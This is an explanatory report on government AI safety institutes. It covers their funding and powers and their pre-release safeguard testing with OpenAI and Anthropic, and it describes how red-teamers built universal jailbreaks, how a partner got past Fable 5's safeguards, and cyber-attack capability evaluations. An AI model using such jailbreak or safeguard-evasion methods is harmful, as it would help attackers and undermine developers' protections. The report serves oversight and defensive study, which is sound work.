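# How government AI safety institutes can influence frontier AI risk: testing, standards, research and convening

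## What an AI safety institute is and how it can change outcomes

An AI safety institute is a technical body that a government sets up to study and test frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, and within a year there were about ten. Their staff test new models for dangerous abilities, such as hacking or help with biological weapons, write guidance on how to run such tests, pay for outside research and brief ministers. Hardly any institutes can order the companies that build these models to do anything, so any influence they have comes through other people's decisions. Britain and the United States have since dropped "safety" from their institutes' official names, but "AI safety institute" remains the general term.

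### Why governments created them

The British institute began with a meeting at 10 Downing Street in 2023, where the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind told Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, that AI's abilities were accelerating. "The pace of development was surprising even to them," Sunak recalled in *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times report published in The Star. He announced the institute in November 2023 at the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park.

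The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) sets out the official case for the institute. Ministers wanted to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from sudden advances in AI. At the time, the companies that made the most advanced models did most of the testing themselves. They followed no common standard, and nobody outside could verify their results. Some tests also require knowledge that governments keep secret. For example, a tester can't judge whether a model's advice on a chemical weapon would work without knowing what does work. Competition law and commercial secrecy also make it hard for rival developers to share what they learn, and the government hoped that the institute could act as a go-between.

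*AI Safety Institutes*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, stresses that nobody can reliably predict how a model will respond to new inputs or where its abilities end, so tests that work on current models may fail on later ones. This is a reason to have permanent staff who keep rebuilding their tests, rather than a single inquiry.

Governments also had to judge when to act. *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, describes two strategies. A government can choose an outcome early and steer towards it, but it may guess wrong about where the danger lies. Or it can gather information first and keep the capacity to act fast later, but harm may occur before rules are in place. An institute suits the second strategy because it gives the state the people and tools it would need to regulate well, even before the state has decided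 whether to regulate.

In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026), a speech at Imperial College, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, cited a precedent from the Industrial Revolution. He said that Parliament's laws to protect children in factories achieved little because the state could not enforce them, so in 1833 it created an inspectorate of four. The parallel is a good one for expertise but a poor one for power, because the inspectors were appointed to enforce laws that already existed. The institute has over a hundred technical experts, by Narayan's count, but as of 2026 Britain has no frontier AI law for them to apply.

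### What sets an institute apart from similar bodies

*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, a paper from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, examines the earliest institutes, those of Britain, the United States and Japan. All three are technical bodies inside government with a mandate for the safety of advanced AI, rather than AI in general, and no regulatory powers.

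That last trait separates them from regulators, which have the legal power to demand documents, impose fines or halt a product, while an institute has to ask companies to cooperate. Under its founding paper, the British institute was not responsible for release decisions and would not label any system as safe. A year later its director and chief technology officer, Ilott and Leung, repeated in *Our First Year* that its tests are not "government safety certificates". They also reported that the government planned to give the institute a basis in statute. Two years on, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) found that it still had no legal power to compel a company to share a model. The European Union's AI Office is the exception among these bodies because it enforces a law. Partly for that reason, CFG concluded that it is not really a safety institute.

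A standards body brings an industry together to agree on a technical standard, a written specification that anyone can use to check a company's practice. A safety institute can supply evidence and drafts for a standard, but its own guidance is not binding. The distinction is less clear in the United States, where the institute is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency. IAPS reports that some analysts complain that the new institutes risk duplicating the work of existing standards bodies.

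An AI safety institute works on many of the same problems as university laboratories, but it chooses questions that are useful to government and withholds many of its findings. Academics set their own research agendas and build careers on publishing. The Star reported that the UK institute shares much of its research only with certain government agencies and companies. The institute recruits from the intelligence services as well as from academia and industry.

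The organisations most similar to government institutes are private evaluators such as METR, a research organisation in Berkeley that tests whether models can operate and copy themselves without human help, and Apollo Research, a London firm that tests models for deception. The Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), a think tank, argues that government institutes have better access to national security information than developers do. They also have better access than private testers. A government institute also answers to elected ministers, but it may be no less dependent on the companies than private testers are. IAPS notes the worry that a close relationship with industry, even a productive one, could affect an institute's impartiality. Ian Hogarth, who cofounded the UK institute and now chairs it, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake to avoid a conflict of interest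 after he joined the institute.

### The main institutes in 2026

Funding and staffing vary greatly between countries. The figures for Britain and the United States are from 2026, and those for the other countries below are from CFG's 2024 comparison.

| Institute | Parent body | Staff and money | Power over companies | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain: AI Security Institute | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | Roughly 100 staff; £360 million in government money | None; tests by agreement | The Star |
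| United States: Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence | NIST, in the Commerce Department | Under a third of the British staff; about $15 million for fiscal 2026 | None; tests by agreement | Transformer |
| Japan: AI Safety Institute | Information-technology Promotion Agency | Budget unclear | None | CFG |
| Singapore: Digital Trust Centre | Info-communications Media Development Authority | S$50 million setup grant (2022) | None | CFG |
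| France: AI Evaluation Center | Inria, a computer science institute, and LNE, a metrology laboratory | Budget unclear | None | CFG |

Canada set aside C$50 million for its institute over five years from 2024. This is less than Britain's funding but more secure than the American institute's, which is granted yearly. CFG left South Korea out of its comparison because the country had announced too little detail. By 2026, CEPA counted South Korea among the founding members of the international network, and listed China, Germany, Brazil and Israel as countries that had set up institutes later.

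The British total cannot be a yearly sum if the UK institute has almost six times the funding of its American counterpart, as *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, reports. Six times the American institute's $15 million is $90 million, or a little under £70 million a year. Even that buys less than it seems to, because the institute competes for staff with companies that offer multimillion-dollar packages, but it pays no one below its senior leaders more than £145,000.

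According to the Institute for Progress (IFP), another think tank, the American figure consists of $10 million from Congress and half of a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. IFP estimates that even a minimal version of the US centre, one that runs basic evaluations and writes baseline standards, needs $26 million a year. The administration's budget request for fiscal 2027 is slightly above that. *NIST Budget Update*, by NIST budget officials Gates and Szakal (2026), shows the centre's funding growing from $11 million to $28 million if Congress agrees.

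Both countries have renamed their institutes and changed some of the emphasis. Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. In 2023 the government had listed bias, discrimination and effects on democracy among its testing priorities, along with misuse, weak safeguards and loss of human control. The Star's account of the institute's work in 2026 lists cyberthreats, chemical and biological weapons, and the manipulation of human behaviour. The British government has also reorganised its departments. In October 2026 the institute still described itself as part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, while Narayan gave his speech as a minister in a new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade.

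The American changes went further. In June 2025, NIST (2025) announced that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was turning the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In September 2026, the White House began officially calling AI "Super Intelligence" (TechSpot, *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers*, 2026), and the centre took its present name to match.

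Its current mandate, on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page, still includes voluntary agreements with developers and unclassified tests for risks such as cyberattack and chemical weapons. The centre must also assess rival countries' AI systems, including by searching for hidden backdoors, and guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". The British paper of 2023 expressed the hope that its institute would lay the foundations of international governance, but an American body with this mandate will cooperate more readily on measurement than on rules.

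The US centre also has no statute establishing it, so a future administration could abolish or redirect it at will. In June 2026, a House committee advanced a bill that would write the centre into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

### Four levers and two alternatives

In this report, a lever is a way for an institute to change what companies or governments do. IAPS lists three functions: research, standards and cooperation. It puts safety evaluations at the centre of all three. Testing produces findings about one particular model, often days before its release, and works so differently from slower research that it makes sense to treat it as a separate lever.

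*Testing* covers two kinds of work. A capability evaluation measures what a model can do, such as how far it gets in attacking a practice network. Red-teaming means attacking the system, with permission, to find ways around its safeguards, which are the training, filters and monitoring that should stop it from helping with harmful requests. Ilott and Leung describe the main methods. In automated benchmarks, the model answers hundreds of questions, which gives a quick measure of its abilities. Specialists then work through threat scenarios with it in depth. In "uplift" studies, which resemble clinical trials, ordinary users attempt a potentially harmful task with the help of AI, and researchers measure how much better they do than without it. All of this is called pre-deployment testing when it happens before release, which requires the developer to grant access early enough.

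*Standard-setting* turns what testers have learned into written guidance that companies, buyers or lawmakers can adopt. In late 2026, for example, NIST was inviting comments on the US centre's draft on how to run uplift studies.

*Research* produces new knowledge about AI risks and remedies, and is done by an institute's own staff or by outsiders it pays. The UK AI Security Institute reports more than £15 million in grant funding.

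*Convening* brings governments, companies and scientists together to share findings and agree on what would count as dangerous. The institutes' own network is one result.

The two obvious alternatives to relying on such a body are binding regulation and voluntary commitments. Binding regulation places legal duties on developers and gives an authority the statutory power to enforce them. Voluntary commitments are public promises by the companies. At the Seoul summit of May 2024, 16 companies promised to identify, assess and manage the risks of their models, and the White House added a voluntary safety pact in September 2026. In practice the three arrangements depend on one another. A regulator needs someone who can tell whether a model is dangerous, and a promise is worth more if an outsider can check it. An institute that tests by agreement already depends on a voluntary commitment, because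 the company must agree to the testing.

### From access to lower risk

Testing, standards, research and convening all reduce risk through the same three steps, each of which must succeed. The institute gets access to a model or to information about it. It then learns something that others did not know. Finally, someone with the power to act on that knowledge does so.

Testing shows the chain most plainly, because it asks what share of new releases end up safer than they would have been without the institute. That difference is the institute's counterfactual effect. If the steps are independent, the share is a product:

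share of releases improved = access × discovery × action

*Access* is the share of new models that the institute can test. *Discovery* is the chance that it finds a serious problem the developer missed, and *action* is the chance that someone fixes the problem or otherwise responds. All the numbers in this table are invented to illustrate the arithmetic.

| Case | Access | Discovery | Action | Releases improved |
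|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 90% | 40% | 50% | 18% |
| Companies withdraw most access | 30% | 40% | 50% | 6% |
| A law guarantees access | 100% | 40% | 50% | 20% |
| Findings usually lead to action | 90% | 40% | 90% | about 32% |

Guaranteeing access adds only two percentage points here, because access was already nearly complete, while raising the chance of action adds about fourteen. Improving a step that succeeds with probability *p* can multiply the result by at most 1/*p*, so the weakest step offers the most room for improvement. Perfect discovery would multiply the starting figure by two and a half, perfect action would double it, and perfect access would increase it by a ninth.

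A legal right of access is still useful because it prevents the case in the second row of the table, where companies or a foreign government cut access to 30%. If there is a one-in-five chance of that happening, the expected share without a law is 0.8 × 18% + 0.2 × 6%, or 15.6%, against 20% with one. The guarantee matters more when voluntary cooperation is less reliable. That cooperation was interrupted in 2026, when the White House asked American developers to hold new models back from the UK institute. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days.

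Access also varies in depth, which a single percentage doesn't show. A tester with "black-box" access can only send a model questions and read its replies, while one with "white-box" access can examine its internal workings. *AI Safety Institutes* warns that the kind of access affects how well safety evaluations work. According to The Star, the UK institute's researchers receive no information about how the top models are trained. In the table, better access of this sort would mean a higher chance of discovery.

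Companies' record of acting on institutes' findings is mixed. CEPA reports that before OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, the UK institute found more than a dozen weaknesses that could have helped users develop biological weapons, and OpenAI fixed them all. In a debate published as Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, a member of the House of Lords said the institute had found ways around the safeguards of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos models before launch, but Anthropic released them regardless. The minister confirmed that the institute had tested both models. The exchange does not establish how much Anthropic fixed before release, so the tests may still have led to changes.

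In Washington, the weak point is inside the government. Transformer reports that the administration blocked Mythos and Fable in 2026 after a contest among presidential advisers, and that the US centre's tests apparently had little influence. No one in the federal government or at the companies is legally required to listen to the centre. Its findings can also fail to reach people outside the government who might use them. In June 2026, a letter from Senator Budd's office (2026) cited reports that the centre had been ordered to stop publishing its test results.

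The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which oversees the AI minister's department, described nearly the same chain in *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026). The committee said that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when the institute and a company disagree about safety.

The formula leaves out the last step, from action to lower risk. An improved release may still be unsafe. The Star reports that the UK institute has found major gaps in every leading model it has tested. This reflects well on its testers, but it also suggests that repairs to one model have not kept the next one secure.

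Standards, research and convening follow the same sequence more slowly. A standard has no effect until companies adopt it or a regulator refers to it. Developers may take years to use a research finding, and a summit matters only if governments behave differently afterwards. The probabilities are much harder to estimate here because so many other people influence the outcome.

The sketch also assumes that the steps are independent and that every model matters equally, and neither assumption is reliable. Companies that welcome testers are probably also the most inclined to fix what the testers find. And if the one model in ten that goes untested carries as much risk as the other nine together, 90% access covers only half the risk. An institute can test open-weight models without permission, because anyone can download their parameters. But nobody can recall these models after publication,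 so a finding can only help others prepare.

An institute can have effects that a count of improved releases would miss. A developer that expects outside testing may look harder for problems beforehand, in which case the institute has more effect even though it finds fewer problems. Over several years, customers, insurers and courts may come to expect outside testing, even of companies that never agreed to it. A government that learns early what a model can do may strengthen its own defences whether or not the developer changes anything. Testing can also do harm if a company or minister treats an uneventful test as proof of safety and takes less care than they would have without it.

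## Testing safeguards with developers before release

Safeguard testing is the most direct way for an institute to change an AI product, because the developer can fix the weaknesses that testers report. A jailbreak is a technique that gets past the safeguards. A universal jailbreak works across a range of harmful requests, so an attacker can reuse it. Developers defend their models in layers. They train the model to refuse harmful requests, run smaller AI systems called classifiers that monitor conversations and block suspicious ones, and ban accounts that are flagged too often.

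Anthropic now depends on these layers to sell its best model to the public. In its June 2026 system card, the technical document that accompanies a release, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It gave Mythos 5 only to selected partners. The public got Fable 5, the same model behind classifiers that pass risky cyber requests to an older, weaker one. If the classifiers fail, the public has something close to the restricted model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the 5.1 versions, published in September, describes the same arrangement.

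### From single tests to continuous work

The British and American institutes began by testing particular models shortly before launch. They agreed in April 2024 to test models jointly, and that autumn they examined Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* lists the results under 19 November and 18 December. The American institute had signed agreements with both companies earlier in the year, and NIST said then that it planned to give them feedback on possible safety improvements.

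By 2025 the work had become continuous. OpenAI and Anthropic each published an account of it on 12 September 2025. Both describe months in which testers repeatedly attacked the safeguards and developers repaired them, and OpenAI says it chose not to tie its work with the UK institute to any one launch. This gives the developer time to fix a design flaw that it could do little more than patch if a tester reported it a week before release.

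### One engagement, May to August 2025

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) contains the fullest public record of an engagement. In May 2025 the UK institute began attacking the safeguards meant to stop OpenAI's products from helping with biological weapons. It continued through the July release of ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks on a computer for its user, and the August release of GPT-5.

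OpenAI gave the testers much more access than customers get. They could use unreleased prototypes of its safeguards and "helpful-only" versions of its models, with some protections removed. With these versions, testers can see what the safeguards block, and so how much a jailbreak has extracted. The testers also saw OpenAI's internal rules on what counts as biological misuse and the written reasoning of the AI monitors that assess conversations. OpenAI switched off some protections so that the team could test others in isolation, and it stopped its enforcement system from banning the testers' accounts.

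The institute's team combined specialists in attacking AI systems and in biosecurity. OpenAI doesn't say how many people took part or how many hours they worked. The two sides met roughly once a week. The testers would attack a prototype, OpenAI would strengthen it, and the testers would try again, sometimes on a configuration OpenAI had built in response to their last results.

The testing produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some led OpenAI to change the product's engineering, some to correct how it enforced its policies, and some to train its classifiers further. The company also improved its monitoring system by measuring it against universal jailbreaks that the institute had found. Attacking the whole product rather than just the model was especially useful, because several of the gaps were in how OpenAI had connected the parts. CEPA's summary says that OpenAI fixed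 all the weaknesses. This goes slightly further than OpenAI's own account, which describes the kinds of repair but doesn't say that every report led to one.

According to OpenAI, the UK institute judged that the safeguards had become substantially stronger by the end of testing. They could still be broken, but a universal attack on the full system now required sophisticated techniques, and developing one triggered so many alerts that OpenAI would probably have banned an ordinary attacker before the attack was ready.

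The public learned of this a month after GPT-5 came out, and mostly from the company being tested. UK AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, which is a few paragraphs long, confirms that the access was "in-depth" and directs readers to the two companies' posts for the details, as does a statement from NIST. It makes sense to keep the reports themselves secret, since a precise description of a jailbreak would show attackers how to use it. But OpenAI could have published how serious each flaw was and how long each repair took without helping an attacker, and those figures would let outsiders judge the engagement for themselves.

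### What the other tests of 2025 found

The US centre also examined ChatGPT Agent for ways an outsider could use it against its user. It had early access to study the design, then attacked the released product in July. It found two previously unknown flaws that could have let a skilled attacker control the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in. At first the testers thought OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless, but by combining conventional hacking with methods specific to AI agents, they produced an attack that worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of the centre reporting them.

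This repair has the clearest timeline of any in the two companies' accounts, and it happened after release, so the product was already in use while the flaws were open. Testing should continue after launch, especially for agents, because their weaknesses depend on the websites and software around them.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes similar work by both institutes on its Constitutional Classifiers, the filters that guard its models against jailbreaks. Testers received several early versions of the classifiers and examined the safeguards of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before release. Anthropic let them start with an unprotected model and move up to the fully protected one. It also showed them the classifier's score for each attempt, so they could see how close it had come to getting through. The teams were in contact every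 day during critical phases.

Most of the findings that Anthropic lists led to patches or better detection, but one led it to restructure its safeguards. The testers built a universal jailbreak that exposed a weakness in the safeguards' design, and Anthropic changed the design to address the whole class of attack. This is better evidence of influence than a long list of patches, because a patch may stop one attack but not similar ones. But Anthropic gives no measurements from before and after the change, so the size of its effect is unknown.

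### How hard the safeguards are to break

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, draws on two years of the institute's tests of more than 30 models, a total repeated in its parent department's 2025–26 annual report (DSIT, 2026). In the safeguard tests, experts pose as attackers and try to extract answers that the company's policies forbid. They succeed if they find a universal jailbreak that reliably gets answers almost as accurate as those from a similarly capable model without safeguards.

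The institute's testers broke the safeguards of every system they tried to break. That may not include all 30 or more models, since the institute does not run every kind of test on every model.

The report compares two leading systems released six months apart, both tested on requests about biological misuse. An expert broke the first system's safeguards in ten minutes, using a method that was already public. Breaking the second system's safeguards took more than seven hours, roughly forty times as long, and required a new jailbreak. The institute expects that a novice would need far longer.

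This comparison covers two models, which the report does not name, in one of the best-defended subjects. Basic jailbreaks that anyone could find worked on some other very recent systems, and the same model was often much easier to break on subjects other than biology. Open-weight models were particularly weak, because anyone who downloads one can remove its protections. Using data from a public competition to attack AI agents, the institute also found that differences in capability explained only about a tenth of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). It concluded that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort the developer puts into them, which is encouraging for an institute whose job is to get developers to put in more.

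Newer results suggest that the effort has to continue. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) includes a section on the UK institute's testing of the model's cyber safeguards. The Decoder reports that the institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had put forward. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but the institute could not verify how well the final version worked. The six hours do not indicate a decline from the seven in the earlier test, because the subject was different. The lack of verification is more worrying, because the 2025 engagement was convincing due to repeated retesting, and without that there is only the developer's opinion that the safeguards are fixed.

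The hours an expert needs to break a safeguard may also be getting less useful as a measure of its strength. In February 2026 the UK institute published an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If software can do most of the searching, a safeguard that takes a specialist seven hours to break is weaker than it sounds, and the money or computing power an attack requires is a better measure.

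### Would someone else have found the flaws?

The institutes do a small part of the testing that now takes place. OpenAI reports that its biological safeguards went through more than 5,000 hours of other testing over three campaigns in 2025. For GPT-5.6, released in July 2026, OpenAI searched automatically for universal jailbreaks, using computing equivalent to running one A100, a common AI chip, for more than 700,000 hours, or about 80 years.

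The UK institute still found a dozen or more problems in 2025, so the other testing had not made it redundant. But the campaigns may have run at the same time, and OpenAI does not say how many of these problems its other testers also found. That would be the most useful number to publish. Suppose an institute finds 12 flaws and the company's testers independently find 40 (these figures are invented). If 8 are on both lists, the institute has added 4. Ecologists use this kind of overlap to estimate how many animals live in a forest, and their simplest formula gives a total of 12 × 40 / 8, or 60 flaws, of which 16 remain undiscovered. If only 2 are on both lists, the institute has added 10, but the estimated total rises to 240, with 190 undiscovered. So the more an outside tester adds, the less safe the product probably is after the repairs. The formula assumes that all flaws are equally easy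 to find. In practice, both groups tend to find the easy ones, so the true total is likely to be higher.

Developers say they value government testers because governments know things they do not. Anthropic mentions expertise in cybersecurity, intelligence analysis and threat modelling. The clearest example is Anthropic's work with a body outside the institutes, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which looks after American nuclear weapons. They worked together on a classifier that detects dangerous questions about nuclear technology, and Anthropic has used it on conversations with Claude. Anthropic credits the result to the government's knowledge of the subject and its own technical skill. A private testing firm could not easily have replaced the NNSA, and nor could an AI safety institute unless the weapons experts agreed to help it.

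Finding most of the flaws that the companies described in September 2025 took skill in attacking software and AI models, which private specialists also have. Secret knowledge matters more for judging how dangerous an answer is once it has got past the safeguards. Anthropic treats the different testers as complementary. Public bounty programmes, which pay outsiders to report flaws, bring in many varied reports, while expert teams can find subtle attacks that take deep technical knowledge to spot.

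The companies also have commercial and political reasons to speak well of the institutes. OpenAI lists wider adoption of AI among the benefits of the work, and has since argued that the federal government should lead the testing of the most advanced systems as part of a single national safety regime. These incentives don't make the companies' accounts false, but they are a reason to give more weight to details that a company would rather not report, such as a working takeover of its own product or a safeguard design that it had to restructure.

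### Did the findings delay or change a release?

The findings changed what the companies released. OpenAI was repairing its safeguards in response to the UK institute before both of its 2025 launches, and Anthropic restructured part of its defences. Neither company's account mentions postponing a launch because of an institute's findings.

The clearest test since then is Fable 5. Anthropic released the model on 9 June 2026 even though, according to the account given in the House of Lords, the UK institute had found ways around its safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) states that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for the model by the end of June. Both statements can be true if the institute's methods worked only on particular requests.

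Three days after the launch, the US government placed Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under export controls. Researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, had prompted the order by getting past Fable 5's safeguards and making it identify software weaknesses. The order barred access for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that users lost access to Fable less than five hours after the White House sent its letter.

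Observers disagree about how dangerous the bypass was. Anthropic found in tests that many less capable models, including some from its competitors, could identify the same software weaknesses. Ma (2026) reported in Fortune that the head of a cybersecurity company who had seen Amazon's research said the research was not geared towards attack. But Tom's Hardware reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, claimed Anthropic had refused to fix the problem before the government acted.

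Anthropic then trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. The US centre tested the old and new safeguards, and according to Anthropic, the centre's researchers agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available again the next day. Anthropic also promised government testers earlier access to new models and their safeguards.

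A company's finding and an export law took Fable 5 off the market, not an institute's test. The US centre's visible role was helping it return. That role is useful because a government that can ban a model in an evening needs someone who can judge when a repair is good enough, or a ban might last for months. But the episode is not evidence that an institute's findings can delay a launch when the developer wants to proceed.

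It also shows that a fix can have drawbacks, since the new classifier blocks more harmless requests from programmers. If Anthropic is right that the bypass revealed only routine defensive work, the public lost some usefulness for very little added safety.

### From a fixed flaw to lower risk

Because of that possibility, the number of flaws found and fixed is a poor measure of how much testing reduces risk. *Our 2025 year in review*, by the institute's director (Beaumont, 2025), reports dozens of vulnerabilities from the biosecurity work with OpenAI and Anthropic, and 62,000 from an exercise in attacking AI agents with the security company Gray Swan. The larger count does not show that the second project reduced risk a thousand times as much as the first.

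Anthropic has since drafted a scale from 0 to 4 for rating the severity of cyber jailbreaks, with each level several times more serious than the one below. The score depends on how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily an attacker could discover it. The company illustrates the first criterion with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model find Log4Shell before anyone else knew of it would have been severe, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because every security scanner already detects the flaw.

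The fourth criterion is relevant to the 2025 engagement. OpenAI points out that the UK institute's special access let it find some failures that would be much harder for a real attacker to reach. Fixing these failures makes less difference now than fixing a flaw that anyone could stumble on, but it may still be worthwhile because attackers' tools are improving.

Even a serious flaw, properly fixed, lowers the overall risk only if the attacker has nowhere else to go. For any harmful task, what matters is the cheapest way in:

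cost of misuse = the lowest cost of jailbreaking any available model that is capable enough for the task

The Trends Report describes two systems, one whose safeguards took ten minutes to break and one whose safeguards took seven hours. If both can do what an attacker wants, the attacker will choose the first, so spending another month strengthening the second won't hinder them. If only the second is capable enough, each extra hour needed to break its safeguards makes an attack harder.

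The strength of safeguards varies widely between developers. In July 2026 FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, tested four leading models under identical conditions to estimate what an attacker would have to pay for reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the tests, while the safeguards on xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be bypassed for under $300. The two models that withstood the tests come from the companies with the longest record of safeguard testing with the institutes. That testing may have contributed, but those companies have also spent heavily on safeguards, and a company that cares about safeguards is more likely to invite testers. Google DeepMind has also worked with the UK institute, but the partnership it signed in late 2025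 centres on research into alignment and the economy.

Strong safeguards at a few companies are therefore most useful while those companies are ahead. UK AISI makes this argument using the idea of an "adaptation buffer", the time between defenders learning of a dangerous capability and attackers being able to use it cheaply. Its report estimated that open models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones. If the leading models' safeguards hold for that long, hospitals and software companies have a few months to prepare before similar capabilities are available without any safeguards. The benefit is temporary and depends on somebody using the time. It also almost disappears if one company at the frontier leaves its model poorly defended.

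The institutes can do little to reach such a company, because they test safeguards by agreement with developers. The UK institute added Microsoft in May 2026 through a partnership that includes safeguard testing. FAR.AI instead publishes a ranking that names the weakest models, along with a minimum standard that consists only of defences other developers already use. This makes it difficult for a company at the bottom of the ranking to argue that those defences are impractical.

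## Measuring hacking ability in 2026 and warning governments

Even when an institute can't get a model fixed, it can warn the people attackers might use it against. The UK institute did this repeatedly in 2026 by measuring how well new models could break into computer networks. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber defence agency, drew on the results in its advice to the public. These warnings reduce risk only if hospitals, businesses and ministries act on them, and there are far more of these organisations than there are AI companies.

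### How a hacking test works

The simplest tests are capture-the-flag tasks. The tester hides a piece of text, the "flag", in a system with a security weakness, and the model must exploit the weakness to retrieve it. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes the institute's 96 narrow tasks of this kind, which span four levels of difficulty. The easiest suit someone with little security knowledge, such as a data analyst, and the hardest usually take a specialist with ten years' experience. The model attempts each task several times, and its score is the average success rate.

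Each of these tasks tests one skill, but a real attack combines dozens of steps across many machines. To measure whether a model can carry out a whole attack, the institute builds cyber ranges, which are practice networks that the model must work through alone. Its best-known range, The Last Ones, imitates a 32-step attack on a company with about 20 machines. The institute estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it. Testers record how many steps the model completes on average and how often it reaches the end.

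The number of complete attacks can jump suddenly. Suppose a model gets past each step with the same probability *p*, and the run ends at the first step it can't get past. It then finishes all 32 steps with probability *p*³², which is 3% if *p* is 90%, 19% if *p* is 95% and 52% if *p* is 98%. Real steps are not equally hard, but a modest gain in reliability can still turn a model that almost never finishes into one that finishes half the time. Governments would get very little warning if the institute counted only complete attacks, so the step counts are worth publishing too.

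The institute tracks the pace of progress with a third measure, the time horizon. It estimates how long a human expert would take over each narrow task, then works out the length of task at which a model still succeeds 80% of the time. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of 16 minutes. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, reports that the institute's estimate of the doubling time fell from 8 months in November 2025 to 4.7 months by February 2026. At the newer rate, the time horizon would grow almost sixfold in a year, rather than almost threefold.

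These estimates are least reliable for the best models. Only six of the tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the institute has timed few people on them. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April, solved all six every time, so the tasks could not show where its limit was. The 4.7-month figure has some outside support, since METR's results for software engineering, a broader skill, imply a doubling time of 4.2 months.

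### What a small budget hides

The results of these tests depend on how much computing the tester allows. Language models read and write text in short pieces called tokens, and testers usually stop a run after a fixed number of them. When the institute measures time horizons, it stops at 2.5 million tokens per task so that it can compare old models with new ones. On The Last Ones it allows 100 million, which cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. At that rate, 2.5 million tokens cost about $2, and anyone seriously trying to hack into a company would spend more.

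The spending cap used to matter much less. Earlier models lost track of what they were doing or failed to recover from mistakes, so a larger budget mostly led to more failure, as the AI Security Institute found in work with the security firm Irregular. Newer models keep making progress when given more budget. Around the start of July 2026, the institute published *More compute, more capability*, a briefing on how spending caps distort test results more broadly. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, by McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, tested up to 12 models on seven sets of problems in software, mathematics, medicine and cybersecurity. According to The Decoder, larger budgets raised success rates by up to 25%, with particularly large gains in cybersecurity and software. The newest models gained the most.

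So a low cap understates what current models can do and makes progress look slower. A poor score may reflect the tester's budget rather than the model's ability, so a minister who took it as reassurance could be badly wrong. The low-cap test is still useful for comparing models over several years, but a warning to defenders needs to reflect what a model can do for a sum that a criminal would be willing to pay.

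### The results, April to December

The institute's first big result of the year came from Mythos Preview. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, none of which any model could complete before April 2025. It was the first model to finish The Last Ones, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, while Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16. Mythos Preview failed on the institute's other range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment, but it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so the test revealed little about its skill with industrial systems.

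A few weeks later, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to finish The Last Ones. An early summary, *AISI Evaluates OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Cyber Capabilities* (2026), reported that it succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts, and the institute's May figures put it at 3 of 10. By then the institute had also tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. Anthropic had not released a new model in between. If a government tests a model only once, before launch, its results can therefore become outdated even while the model's name stays the same.

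GPT-5.5 also mattered because it came from a second company. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, the institute thinks hacking skill is increasingly a by-product of general improvements in programming and working independently. If so, a developer may unintentionally build a model that is good at hacking, so testers can't rely on companies' intentions when choosing which models to examine.

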